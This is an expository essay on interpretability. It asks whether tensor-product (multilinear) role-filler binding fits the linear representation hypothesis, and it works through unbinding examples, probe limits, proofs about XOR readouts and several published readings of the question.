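# Is Multilinear Binding Compatible with the Linear Representation Hypothesis?

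## Directions, probes and the problem of who has which property

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a neural network encodes concepts as directions in the space of its internal activity, and that the contributions of different concepts add up. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute and how, rely on it heavily because adding and subtracting vectors is simple. But binding, the information about which property belongs to which entity rather than just which entities and properties are present, is hard to reconcile with a code that only adds.

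Suppose a network has one vector, a list of numbers, for each of the concepts X, Y, red and blue, and encodes a scene by summing the vectors of everything in it. A scene in which X is red and Y is blue is encoded as x + red + y + blue, and a scene in which X is blue and Y is red is encoded as x + blue + y + red. These sums are the same vector, so no later layer that receives only this vector can distinguish the two scenes, however large or well trained it is.

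*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the problem with a red apple and a green pear, calls it the "superposition catastrophe", and traces a simple form of it to Rosenblatt in 1961. The same problem affects relations. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out that a duck vector plus a capybara vector fits a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck equally well. A language model keeps a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so it could avoid some of this ambiguity by leaving each colour at the token of its own entity. But some single vectors do seem to hold several bindings at once. For example, in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) study the vector at a sentence's closing full stop, where earlier researchers had found the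 content of the whole sentence.

### Activations and what researchers do with them

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of a network produces for an input. If the list has d entries, the activation is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, "red" is one such direction, and the more strongly red is present, the further the activation lies along it.

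The idea became popular with word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language systems learned for single words, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". How well this holds depends a lot on the test. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that one popular set of embeddings reportedly solved 75% of such analogies on the usual benchmarks but under 30% on a larger one. They also count five papers that used the hypothesis by name up to the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

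This work often uses linear probes, steering and ablation. A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations to detect a concept. It computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the entries of the activation h plus a constant, so it never multiplies two entries of h together. In steering, the researcher replaces h with h + cv while the network runs, for some vector v and strength c, and observes how the output changes. In ablation, the researcher removes the component of h along a direction v of length 1, by replacing h with h − (v·h)v, and checks what the model can no longer do. Researchers can ablate a whole subspace, such as a plane, in the same way.

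Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the vectors in these three operations should not be treated as one object. Their example is work by Arditi and colleagues on how models refuse requests. Arditi's group estimated a vector as the difference between two average activations, added it to activations in one experiment, and projected it out in another. Both interventions worked, and the group took both as evidence for a single refusal direction. But the vector's length affects only the result of adding it, not the result of projecting it out.

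A concept's write direction (the vector the network adds to encode it) can differ from its read direction (the vector of weights in a probe that detects it), even in a perfectly additive code. Suppose a network with two-dimensional activations adds (1, 0) for "red" and (1, 1) for "square". A probe that gives 1 for red and 0 for square must have the weight vector (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the red vector.

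### Three claims under one name

Yao and colleagues treat the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims. Three of these claims matter for binding, and much of the confusion comes from them.

The sum claim is that an activation is a weighted sum of concept vectors, h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, in which each concept contributes the same vector whatever else is in the sum. There can be more concepts than dimensions, which researchers call superposition, if few concepts are active at a time and their vectors are nearly perpendicular. Zhang and McCoy formalise the hypothesis in this additive form. This is the form that fails on the two scenes, at least while the only concepts available are X, Y, red and blue.

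The probe claim is that a linear probe can read the concept off the activation. The steering claim is that adding one fixed vector changes the concept without changing other concepts. Leaving other concepts unchanged matters a lot in practice. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that linearity is the reason to expect an added vector to have an effect, and that the independence of concepts is the reason to hope the effect is limited to the intended concept.

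Evidence for the probe claim may not support the steering claim. If the French texts in a training set were mostly about men, a probe for French could also learn to detect maleness. It would still predict French well, but steering with its weights might change the gender of the people in the text along with the language.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) gave these ideas their best-known formal versions in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They analyze the last step of a language model, where the model has turned the text so far into a vector λ and has a vector γ(y) for every possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). They define a concept as something with two values that can be changed in isolation, such as male to female. Words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen", are counterfactual pairs.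 Two concepts are causally separable if all combinations of their values make sense. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

Park and colleagues' subspace version requires that γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and all other such differences point in the same direction, γ̄. The measurement version follows from this. If the next word must be one of the two in a pair, the log-odds between them are a positive multiple of λ·γ̄, where λ is the context vector, so γ̄ works as a linear probe. For the intervention version, they compare contexts instead of words, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", and require that these differences share a direction λ̄. Adding λ̄ to the context vector then raises the odds of the target concept and leaves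 the odds of every causally separable concept unchanged. In general, γ̄ and λ̄ are different vectors, but they coincide under what Park and colleagues call a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular.

The subspace version is weaker than the sum claim, though the two are easy to confuse. It requires the differences to share a direction but lets them have any length. Under the sum claim, gender and royalty each contribute one fixed vector, so "queen" minus "king" must equal "woman" minus "man" exactly.

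Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of 27 concepts, the differences between counterfactual pairs aligned with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its parts. The French-to-Spanish direction, estimated from word pairs, separated French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male-to-female direction did not. When they steered the model along the male-to-female direction as it was about to complete "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word. In related experiments, this steering barely changed the odds of "King" against "king".

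These results support the probe and steering claims, with two limits. First, the theory covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, though people often cite it for the middle layers too. Second, and directly relevant to binding, each test concerns a single feature of the text or of the next word. No test checks whether a vector can change the gender of just one person in a text about two people, one male and one female.

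The hypothesis has since widened to include features with more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. They count a circle as a single two-dimensional feature, rather than two one-dimensional ones, if no rotation of the axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues therefore replace each concept vector in the sum with a small subspace, in which the concept can take a range of positions.

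Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), thought this still deserves the word "linear". He admitted that his team's earlier definition had conflated the idea that concepts are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that their contributions add and that a more intense concept is represented by a longer vector. He thought that losing one-dimensionality would change little in interpretability work, but that losing addition would send it "back to the drawing board".

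The significance of a counterexample also depends on the scope of the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction between a strong version, on which networks represent all features as directions, and a weak version, on which they represent some features that way. A single well-established binding code that breaks additivity would refute only the strong version. Almost nothing could refute the weak version, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis.

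### Roles, fillers and the tensor product

The simplest way to distinguish the two scenes is an atomic pair code, which assigns a separate vector to each of red-X, blue-X, red-Y and blue-Y. The activation is still a sum of vectors, and it now differs between the scenes. But ten entities and ten colours need a hundred vectors instead of twenty, and the code doesn't represent the fact that red-X and red-Y share a colour.

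In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1988), Smolensky criticised networks that dedicated one unit to each possible element in each possible position for similar reasons. Most of the units went unused, sequences had a fixed maximum length, and similar sequences had dissimilar codes. He proposed dividing a structure into roles and fillers. A role is a place in the structure, such as an entity, a board square or the subject of a sentence, and a filler is whatever occupies that place, such as a colour, a piece or a word. In the two scenes, the roles are X and Y and the fillers are red and blue.

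Each role and each filler has a vector. The outer product f ⊗ r binds a filler f to a role r. It is a table with a row for each entry of f and a column for each entry of r, and each cell holds the product of its row's entry and its column's entry. The tensor product representation (TPR) of a whole structure is the sum of the tables for all its bindings.

A small numerical example shows how this separates the scenes. Let red = (1, 2), blue = (3, 1), X = (1, 1) and Y = (1, −1).

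| Scene | First column of the table | Second column of the table |
|---|---|---|
| X red, Y blue | (4, 3) | (−2, 1) |
| X blue, Y red | (4, 3) | (2, −1) |

The first column is red + blue in both scenes, which is the same ambiguous sum as before. The second column is red − blue in one scene and blue − red in the other, so its sign encodes the binding.

The role vectors here overlap because both have nonzero values in both entries. If they were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the table would have a separate column for each entity, a special case that many networks of the 1980s already used. Smolensky showed that a simple operation called unbinding can recover each filler even when the roles overlap, as long as they are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) attributes the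 turn towards binding operations to the superposition catastrophe.

There is an obvious practical objection. The table for two vectors with a thousand entries each has a million entries, and Wattenberg and Viégas call the outer product "a cheat" for that reason. A real network would have to squeeze the table into an ordinary activation. Zhang and McCoy use a formula that allows for this:

h = W vec(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

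The sum runs over all the bindings in the input, vec lays the table out as one long column, W is a fixed matrix that maps that column to a vector the size of the activation, and b is a constant offset.

The outer product is linear in each argument. When the role is fixed, doubling the filler doubles the table, and the table for a sum of two fillers is the sum of their tables. The same is true of the role when the filler is fixed. But the product is not linear in the two together, because doubling both makes the table four times as large, just as doubling both the width and height of a rectangle quadruples its area. Mathematicians call such a product bilinear, or multilinear when it may have more than two factors. Smolensky gives an example with three factors, from a model of English past tenses, in which the vowel of "week" combines with the consonants before and after it.

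A TPR adds across bindings but multiplies inside each one, so its relation to the linear representation hypothesis is open to dispute. Changing X from blue to red changes the table by (red − blue) ⊗ X. Making the same color change to Y changes it by (red − blue) ⊗ Y, and with the numbers above the two changes are perpendicular. Each change is a direction, but neither is a direction for "red" independent of the object. Whether such a code is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis may depend on whether the hypothesis is taken as the sum claim, the probe claim or the steering claim.

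## What a tensor-product code makes linear and what it does not

Adding the tables of several bindings mixes their entries, and later layers receive only the sum. The code is useful only if those layers can recover the separate fillers. Smolensky's unbinding operation does this with one matrix multiplication, provided the role vectors are linearly independent. Working through it also shows which statements about a scene a linear probe can detect.

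### Unbinding, step by step

All the examples below use red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), X = (1, 0) and Y = (0.6, 0.8). The colour vectors are perpendicular. The role vectors, X and Y, both have length 1 but overlap, with a dot product of 0.6 (an angle of about 53 degrees). The tables for the four possible scenes are as follows.

| Scene | Top row (red) | Bottom row (blue) |
|---|---|---|
| X red, Y blue | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
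| X blue, Y red | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Both red | (1.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| Both blue | (0, 0) | (1.6, 0.8) |

Red and blue each use a single entry, so each colour's row is the sum of the role vectors of the entities with that colour.

The obvious way to recover X's colour is to take the dot product of each row of the table with X's role vector, (1, 0). When X is red and Y is blue, the result is (1, 0.6), or red + 0.6 blue. X's colour has the larger weight, but the result also includes Y's colour with a weight of 0.6, which is the dot product of the two role vectors.

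A different vector removes the leak. Multiplying the table by any vector u gives

(Σ f ⊗ r) u = Σ (r·u) f

so the fillers come out as a weighted sum, and u determines the weights. To get X's filler alone, we need a vector u with X·u = 1 and Y·u = 0. The first condition makes the first entry of u equal to 1. The second then requires 0.6 + 0.8a = 0, where a is the other entry, so a = −0.75. The unbinding vector for X is therefore (1, −0.75), and the same steps give (0, 1.25) for Y. When X is red and Y is blue, multiplying the table by (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the red row and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the blue row, which is exactly red.

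Smolensky also requires each role to have only one filler. If the role vectors are the columns of a matrix R, the unbinding vectors are the rows of a matrix U for which UR is the identity matrix. Such a U exists exactly when the columns of R are linearly independent. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) contains a proof in this form. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) assumes perpendicular vectors for convenience, but notes that its results also hold for independent vectors if unbinding vectors replace the original ones in the readout. The same method works for products of three or more vectors. If a code multiplies a relation by two entities, the unbinding vectors of the relation and one entity together recover the other entity.

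Suppose a third entity, Z, has the role vector X + Y = (1.6, 0.8). Any u that gives 1 with X and 0 with Y also gives 1 with Z, so a readout of X's colour always adds in Z's. A scene containing only a red Z also has the same table as a scene in which X and Y are both red, so no readout, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish them. At most two role vectors can be linearly independent in two dimensions, which is why Zhang and McCoy give their role vectors more dimensions than there are roles.

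*Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (Qiu, 2023) makes the stricter claim that unbinding can be exact only if the role vectors are perpendicular. X and Y are a counterexample, since they aren't perpendicular and the unbinding above is exact. The mistake is in a step that takes the part of one role vector perpendicular to another and writes it as a combination of role vectors that leaves out the first. Here that would mean writing Y − 0.6X = (0, 0.8) without using Y, which is impossible when the role vectors are linearly independent. Qiu's condition is correct for a network that unbinds with the role vectors themselves.

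Overlap does amplify noise, though. Both unbinding vectors have length 1.25. If every entry of the table carries independent noise of the same size, reading through a vector multiplies the noise by that vector's length, so X and Y come out with 25% more noise than they would with perpendicular roles. For two role vectors of length 1 with dot product c, the unbinding vectors have length 1/√(1 − c²). This is about 2.3 when c = 0.9 and about 7.1 when c = 0.99, so role vectors can be independent and still be nearly useless because of noise.

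Zhang and McCoy use a regularised inverse because their role vectors are noisy estimates. This makes the unbinding vectors shorter but introduces a small leak between roles. With their setting, the unbinding vector for X in our example would be about (0.87, −0.56). Its length would be 1.04 instead of 1.25, but it would recover only 87% of X's colour and add 7% of Y's.

### Bilinear to write, but not always linear to read

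So far the readout has had access to the whole table. In a real network the activation is W vec(Σ f ⊗ r) + b, and W may discard part of the table. Suppose W keeps the first column and drops the second. The activation then has two entries:

| Scene | Activation | X's colour | Y's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both blue | (0, 1.6) | blue | blue |
| X blue, Y red | (0.6, 1) | blue | red |
| X red, Y blue | (1, 0.6) | red | blue |
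| Both red | (1.6, 0) | red | red |

These four points lie on a straight line, in the order of the rows. The output of a linear probe only rises, only falls or stays constant along a line, so a threshold can cut the line in only one place. One cut is enough to separate X's colours, which run blue, blue, red, red, but not Y's, which run blue, red, blue, red. No linear probe can therefore read Y's colour, even though the network still writes each colour bilinearly and the four activations are distinct.

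Dropping the column reduces the role vectors to single numbers, 1 for X and 0.6 for Y, so they are now linearly dependent. Exact unbinding is therefore impossible for both entities, although a threshold still happens to work for the one with the larger number.

A linear probe can't establish whether a network binds by multiplication. The probe may fail to find a binding that the network did write by multiplication, and a probe that succeeds would also succeed on an atomic pair code, which requires no multiplication.

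W usually has to compress the table a lot. In one of Zhang and McCoy's experiments, the table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries and the activation has 256. No matrix can undo such a compression for every possible table. They found that a regularised inverse of W often works anyway, but had no principled explanation for this. They suggested that the tables may not fill the whole space, and a count supports this. The sequences in that experiment had six positions and a vocabulary of twenty numbers, so every table is a sum of tables for individual number-position pairs, of which there are 6 × 20 = 120. The tables therefore span at most 120 dimensions, and 256 entries are enough to keep them all distinct.

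### Statements that have a direction

A statement about a scene has a direction if one fixed set of probe weights, with a threshold, separates the scenes where it is true from those where it is false. If the code keeps the whole table, we can arrange the weights as a table too, and the probe multiplies matching cells and adds the results. When the weights have the form a ⊗ u, this is the same as unbinding with u and taking the dot product of the result with a.

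| Question | Weights | X red, Y blue | X blue, Y red | Both red | Both blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is X red? | red ⊗ (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is Y red? | red ⊗ (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| How many things are red? | red ⊗ (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Do X and Y have the same colour? | none exist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"X is red" has a direction as long as X is an entity chosen in advance. The read direction, red ⊗ (1, −0.75), is about 37 degrees from the write direction, red ⊗ (1, 0).

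The probes for red-X and red-Y also differ more than the directions they detect. The write directions have a cosine of 0.6, so ablating one also removes part of the other. But the read directions have a cosine of −0.6, because each unbinding vector must be orthogonal to the other entity's role vector. A researcher who compared only the probes' weights might conclude that the network represents red in opposing ways for X and Y, when it uses the same red vector for both.

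The code also has a direction for the number of red things. Adding the two unbinding vectors gives (1, 0.5), which has a dot product of 1 with both X and Y, so the weights red ⊗ (1, 0.5) count the red things. A threshold of 0.5 on this count detects that at least one thing is red, and a threshold of 1.5 detects that both are. This direction is the closest the code has to one for "red" in general. But the count is 1 whether X or Y is the red one, so it contains no binding information.

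A linear map can also recover which entities are red, if its output can be a vector rather than a single number. The code treats roles and fillers symmetrically, so the red vector can unbind roles just as a role's unbinding vector recovers fillers. In the example, this gives the top row of the table, which is (1, 0) when only X is red, (0.6, 0.8) when only Y is, and the sum of these vectors when both are.

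### A rule in place of a direction

No fixed direction represents "E is red" when E may be any entity, because a probe with fixed weights gives only one number per scene. If X is red and Y is blue, that number would have to be both high for E = X and low for E = Y.

The code has a rule that produces a direction for each entity E by taking its unbinding vector u_E and forming red ⊗ u_E. Zhang and McCoy write this rule out for activations. Their constructed probe applies an approximate inverse of W to get back to the table, unbinds with the vector for the chosen role, and then compares the result with the vectors of all possible fillers. These steps are all linear, so for any one role they combine into a single weight matrix, which is an ordinary linear probe. Among these components, only the unbinding vector changes with the role.

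Under a tensor product code, once the role vectors are known, a red probe for one entity determines the red probe for every other entity. An atomic pair code has no such rule, so a researcher can't infer its direction for red-Y from its direction for red-X. Much of the dispute about binding and the linear representation hypothesis is over whether "linear" should cover this kind of rule.

### Why "the same colour" has no direction

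The last row of the table above has no weights because none can exist, as a short proof shows. RR denotes the activation when both entities are red, BB when both are blue, RB when X is red and Y is blue, and BR when X is blue and Y is red.

RR + BB and RB + BR are equal because each contains one red X, one blue X, one red Y and one blue Y. In the example, both sums are the table with (1.6, 0.8) in each row. This means no linear probe with weights w and bias b can give a positive output for RR and BB and a negative output for RB and BR. The first two outputs would add up to w·(RR + BB) + 2b, which would have to be positive, and the other two to w·(RB + BR) + 2b, which would have to be negative, but these are the same number.

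Compressing the table with W doesn't remove the limit, because a linear map sends equal sums to equal sums. The proof assumes only that each entity's colour contributes its own vector, whatever the other entity's colour. It doesn't use multiplication, so it applies equally to an atomic pair code. The limit comes from adding the bindings together, so the sum claim alone implies it.

A quadratic readout can detect whether X and Y have the same colour, which a linear readout cannot. It unbinds each object's colour and takes the dot product of the two results, which is 1 if the colours match and 0 if they don't. Each result is linear in the activation, so their dot product is quadratic. A network can also compute the comparison in one of its nonlinear layers and write the answer into the activation as a new vector. That vector gives "same colour" a direction from that layer on, which the tensor-product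 code alone does not provide.

"X and Y have different colours" is an example of exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Linear probes sometimes do detect XORs in language models, even XORs with no apparent use. One commenter on the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* explains this by saying that networks compute one feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, for example because both compete for the same attention heads. In that case RR + BB would no longer exactly equal RB + BR, and a probe could use the difference.

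This doesn't contradict the proof, but it means that an XOR probe measures how far the code departs from pure addition. The score has to be well above chance to be evidence of a departure. If the four scenes are equally common, a probe that only detects "at least one is red" gets 75% on the task of detecting different colours, because it is right about three of the four. Another commenter tried to reproduce the effect in a different model and reported, with low confidence, over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR. A purely additive code could produce those numbers.

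The same proof covers a case that is closer to how people use language models. Suppose the activation is the scene vector plus a vector for the question, q_X if the question is about X and q_Y if it is about Y. A direction for "the entity being asked about is red" would have to separate RB + q_X and BR + q_Y, where this is true, from RB + q_Y and BR + q_X, where it is false. Both pairs add up to RB + BR + q_X + q_Y, so again no linear threshold can separate them.

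A network that answers such questions must combine the question with the scene nonlinearly. Multiplication is the natural choice, because unbinding multiplies the scene's table by a vector for the entity. Once the question has determined that vector, the remaining computation is linear.

### Every bilinear binding is a linear map of the tensor product

Other ways of binding two vectors might seem to escape these limits, but none of the bilinear ones do. If B(f, r) is any bilinear binding, then there is exactly one linear map M such that

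B(f, r) = M vec(f ⊗ r)

for all f and r. Mathematicians call this the universal property of the tensor product. The proof takes one line. Write f as a sum of its entries times the basis vectors eᵢ, and write r in the same way with basis vectors eⱼ. Bilinearity then gives B(f, r) = Σ fᵢrⱼ B(eᵢ, eⱼ). The products fᵢrⱼ are the cells of the table, so M only has to send the cell in row i and column j to the vector B(eᵢ, eⱼ).

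Qiu derives this for any binding that respects superposition, meaning that binding a weighted sum of vectors gives the same weighted sum of their separate bindings. He argues that this requirement makes the binding multilinear, so the tensor product is the most general option.

Holographic reduced representations, a well-known alternative, bind two vectors of N entries into a third vector of N entries, which avoids the enormous table. *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* (2022) places them at one end of a family of bindings, with the full tensor product and its N² entries at the other. Holographic binding sums the table's cells along each diagonal, wrapping around at the edge. For our two-by-two tables, the first entry of the result is the top left cell plus the bottom right cell, and the second is the sum of the other two.

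The scene with X red and Y blue becomes (1.8, 0.6), the reverse becomes (0.6, 1.8), both red becomes (1.6, 0.8), and both blue becomes (0.8, 1.6). These points again lie on a line, and the effect is the same as dropping a column. A threshold can read X's colour but not Y's. Holographic representations normally have hundreds or thousands of entries, which makes the interference look more like noise, but they are still compressed tables.

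The universal property has two consequences. First, Zhang and McCoy's formula covers every code that binds bilinearly and adds up its bindings, because the formula's matrix W can absorb M. Second, the impossibility results hold for every bilinear code, because anything that has no direction in the tensor product can't have one in the code. If a linear probe with weights w worked on the output of M, a probe with weights Mᵀw would work on the tensor product itself.

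But the property does not establish whether any particular network binds bilinearly, or guarantee that M preserves enough of the table for unbinding. It also makes a bilinear code easy to fit to a small dataset. The tables red ⊗ X, red ⊗ Y, blue ⊗ X and blue ⊗ Y are linearly independent, so a linear map can send them to any four vectors, including four unrelated directions from an atomic pair code. With two colours and two entities, the claim that a network binds bilinearly therefore adds no constraint beyond additivity.

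The claim becomes testable when there are many more pairs than cells in the table. If ten colours have three-dimensional vectors and ten entities have four-dimensional vectors, the table has twelve cells. All hundred pair vectors must then be linear combinations of the same twelve vectors, with coefficients that factor into a colour part and an entity part. A random atomic code in a large enough space would almost certainly violate this. Another good test is to fit the vectors on some pairs and predict the rest. The sizes of the filler and role vectors therefore matter a lot when a study reports that a tensor product fits its activations.

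Exact readout limits how small the table can get. Qiu shows that exact linear detection of every possible pair of d objects needs at least d² dimensions. By the same argument, a code for ten colours and ten entities needs a hundred dimensions if a linear probe for each pair is to give exactly 1 when that pair is present and 0 when another pair is. The atomic pair code also needs a hundred, so the tensor product saves no space if every pair must be exactly readable. Its advantage is that the network has fewer vectors to learn and can handle new combinations. A code with a smaller table has to tolerate some error or give up some of its linear readouts.

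### Tags that change from scene to scene

In all these examples, X has the same role vector in every scene. That suits a board square or the subject of a sentence, but is less plausible for objects that a network has never encountered. A network could instead use binding tags. It would give each object in a scene an available vector as its tag, and attach that tag to both the object's colour and its shape. It could assign the tags differently in the next scene.

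Let the tags be p = (1, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.8), the same vectors as before but no longer tied to particular entities. The fillers are now red, blue, square and circle, and each has a row in the table. We want to know whether the scene contains a red square.

| Scene | Red row | Blue row | Square row | Circle row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | p | q | p | q |
| The same, with tags swapped | q | p | q | p |
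| Red circle and blue square | p | q | q | p |
| The same, with tags swapped | q | p | p | q |

Red, blue, square and circle are present in all four rows of this table. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use "feature code" for a list of the features present and "object code" for a list of the objects present, with each object defined by its combination of features. The feature code is the same in every row, so only the object code separates scenes with a red square from scenes without one.

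The earlier proof applies directly. The two activations with a red square sum to p + q in every column, as do the two without one. Therefore, no linear probe can separate the first pair from the second.

A quadratic readout can detect whether one object is both red and square. It takes the dot product of the red row and the square row. If one object is both, the two rows hold the same tag, and the result is p·p = 1 or q·q = 1. Otherwise they hold different tags, and the result is p·q = 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 separates the two cases. With perpendicular tags the results would be 1 and 0, and in larger scenes the dot product would count the red squares. The readout is quadratic because both rows come from the same activation, so the dot product multiplies entries of that activation with each other. Since a readout of degree one can't do this, two is the minimum degree.

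Fixed roles wouldn't make "there is a red square" linear either. If p always belonged to X and q always belonged to Y, the table above would list four different scenes, and the same sums would still be equal. But with fixed roles, a probe could detect that X in particular is a red square by adding the readouts for "X is red" and "X is square" and applying a threshold of 1.5.

This no longer works with fresh tags, because the object with tag p in one scene is unrelated to the object with tag p in the next. Averaged over the two ways of assigning the tags, the output of any linear probe is the same for a red square and a blue circle as for a red circle and a blue square. The probe can still count red objects or count squares, but it can't reliably tell whether the red object is the square.

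A network could avoid the problem by first forming a single vector for "red square" and attaching the tag to that. "There is a red square" would then have a direction, just as "something is red" does. But the network would need a separate vector for every combination of colour and shape, which binding was supposed to make unnecessary.

Quadratic readouts are ordinary for a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Its attention mechanism compares two positions in the input by applying a linear map to each of their activations and taking the dot product of the results, which is the operation needed to check whether two tags match. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) makes this connection after finding that quadratic probes beat linear ones at detecting whether two patches of an image belong to the same object. Huang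 and colleagues found that the binding information in an image model's summary vector is largely quadratic too.

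## The two readings and what each predicts for probes and ablations

People who accept this algebra can still disagree about what it implies for the linear representation hypothesis. On the slot-by-slot reading, the hypothesis survives because, for any fixed entity, colour behaves just as the hypothesis requires. On the shared-structure reading, listing separate directions for red-X, red-Y and so on leaves out the main fact about the code, which is that all these directions come from one red vector. That vector has no direction of its own in the activations.

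The two readings describe the same code, so no experiment can tell them apart. Researchers can still test whether a model uses the tensor product or another code, and the two readings lead them to look for different things.

### The hypothesis slot by slot

Zhang and McCoy make the slot-by-slot case most directly when they write that TPRs "encapsulate" the linear representation hypothesis while adding structure to it. If red-X counts as a concept with the vector W vec(red ⊗ X), a tensor product code satisfies the sum claim, apart from the constant offset b. An atomic pair code also satisfies the sum claim, but its pair vectors needn't factor into a colour and a role. The tensor product claim is therefore stronger, and any evidence for it also supports the sum claim over pairs.

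Steering also works one slot at a time. If X is blue and Y is red, adding (red − blue) ⊗ X changes the red row from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.6, 0.8) and the blue row from (1, 0) to (0, 0), which gives the table for two red entities. Only X's colour has changed, and the same vector would work if Y were blue. Making X a more intense red lengthens X's contribution without changing its direction, so the code also meets both of Chris Olah's conditions for calling a representation linear.

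Under Park and colleagues' definition, whether multilinear binding is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis depends on what counts as a concept, and much of the disagreement is about this. If the concept is "the colour of X", every change from blue to red adds a multiple of (red − blue) ⊗ X, so all the differences share a direction. If the concept is just "colour", with no entity specified, the differences for X and Y have a cosine of 0.6, but the definition requires 1.

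Defining concepts too specifically would make the hypothesis unfalsifiable. If every complete scene counted as a concept, every code would satisfy the sum claim, because each activation would be a "sum" of one vector. The slot-by-slot reading can fail, because it implies that X's colour contributes the same vector whatever colour Y has, and a network could easily violate this. But it is still a weak claim, because an atomic pair code passes every test of one slot at a time, whether the test uses a probe or a steering vector.

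Zhang and McCoy reject the atomic version because it needs many concepts and omits the relations between them. The number of concepts matters more at larger scales. Their test sentences use five verbs and 77 occupations, each of which can be subject or object. An atomic code for these needs 159 vectors, and a tensor product needs 85 (82 words and three roles), a modest reduction. With 50,000 words and 20 grammatical slots, an atomic code would need a million vectors and a tensor product would need 50,020. The missing relations are a problem at any scale, and Zhang and McCoy agree on this with people who are much less comfortable with the word "linear".

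### "Red" without a direction of its own

Wattenberg and Viégas ask what happens when a researcher searches a network for concept vectors using tools that assume an unordered bag of them, but the network encodes relations.

Their simplest case gives each slot a fixed matrix. To encode the ordered pair (x, y), the network computes Ax + By, so red in the first slot contributes A·red and red in the second contributes B·red. If A and B are random, these two vectors are nearly perpendicular. Researchers often search for concept vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Trained on these activations, it would probably list A·red and B·red as separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echo" features. Two slots would double the size of the dictionary, and three would triple it.

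This code is closer to a tensor product than it looks. W can be split into two blocks, W₁ for the first column of the table and W₂ for the second. A filler f then contributes W₁f in X's slot and (0.6W₁ + 0.8W₂)f in Y's slot. Each slot has its own matrix, as in Wattenberg and Viégas's formula, but that matrix is a weighted sum of the blocks of W, with the entries of the role vector as weights. If the role vectors have as many entries as there are slots, there are enough blocks to give every slot any matrix, and the two codes are the same.

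Echo features could mislead researchers trying to change a model's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector. Toxic content then appears as v when the current token is toxic and as Av when the previous one was. A researcher who trained a probe only on harmless function words might find Av. The probe could predict toxic output well, yet subtracting Av might do little if later layers depend mainly on v. The best steering vector would be an unequal mixture of the two, and the researcher would have to find it by trial. Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge that this is speculative, but they cite several reports in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for controlling it.

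Outer products could make the duplication much worse. If each factor is a sum drawn from m features, there are m² possible pair vectors. A sparse autoencoder might find "inspiring" and "architecture" but never "inspiring architecture", because the combination is too rare in its training data. Wattenberg and Viégas report that the dictionary Bricken and colleagues extracted from a small language model has no single feature for English prepositions, but has one for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. I think this is weak evidence for multiplication, since a network that learned the two features separately would produce the same entries.

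Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, give the reading its most precise form. They study OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, and find that they can rebuild its separate square-and-colour probes from one set of square vectors, one set of colour vectors and a linear map. In their formulas, each probe direction is the fixed linear map applied to r ⊗ f, the tensor product of a square vector and a colour vector. They suggest that the directions researchers find may be "projections" of something more structured, but they explicitly don't claim that the model itself computes tensor products. Their suggestion is about how the directions relate to one another, and it is compatible with every direction being real and useful.

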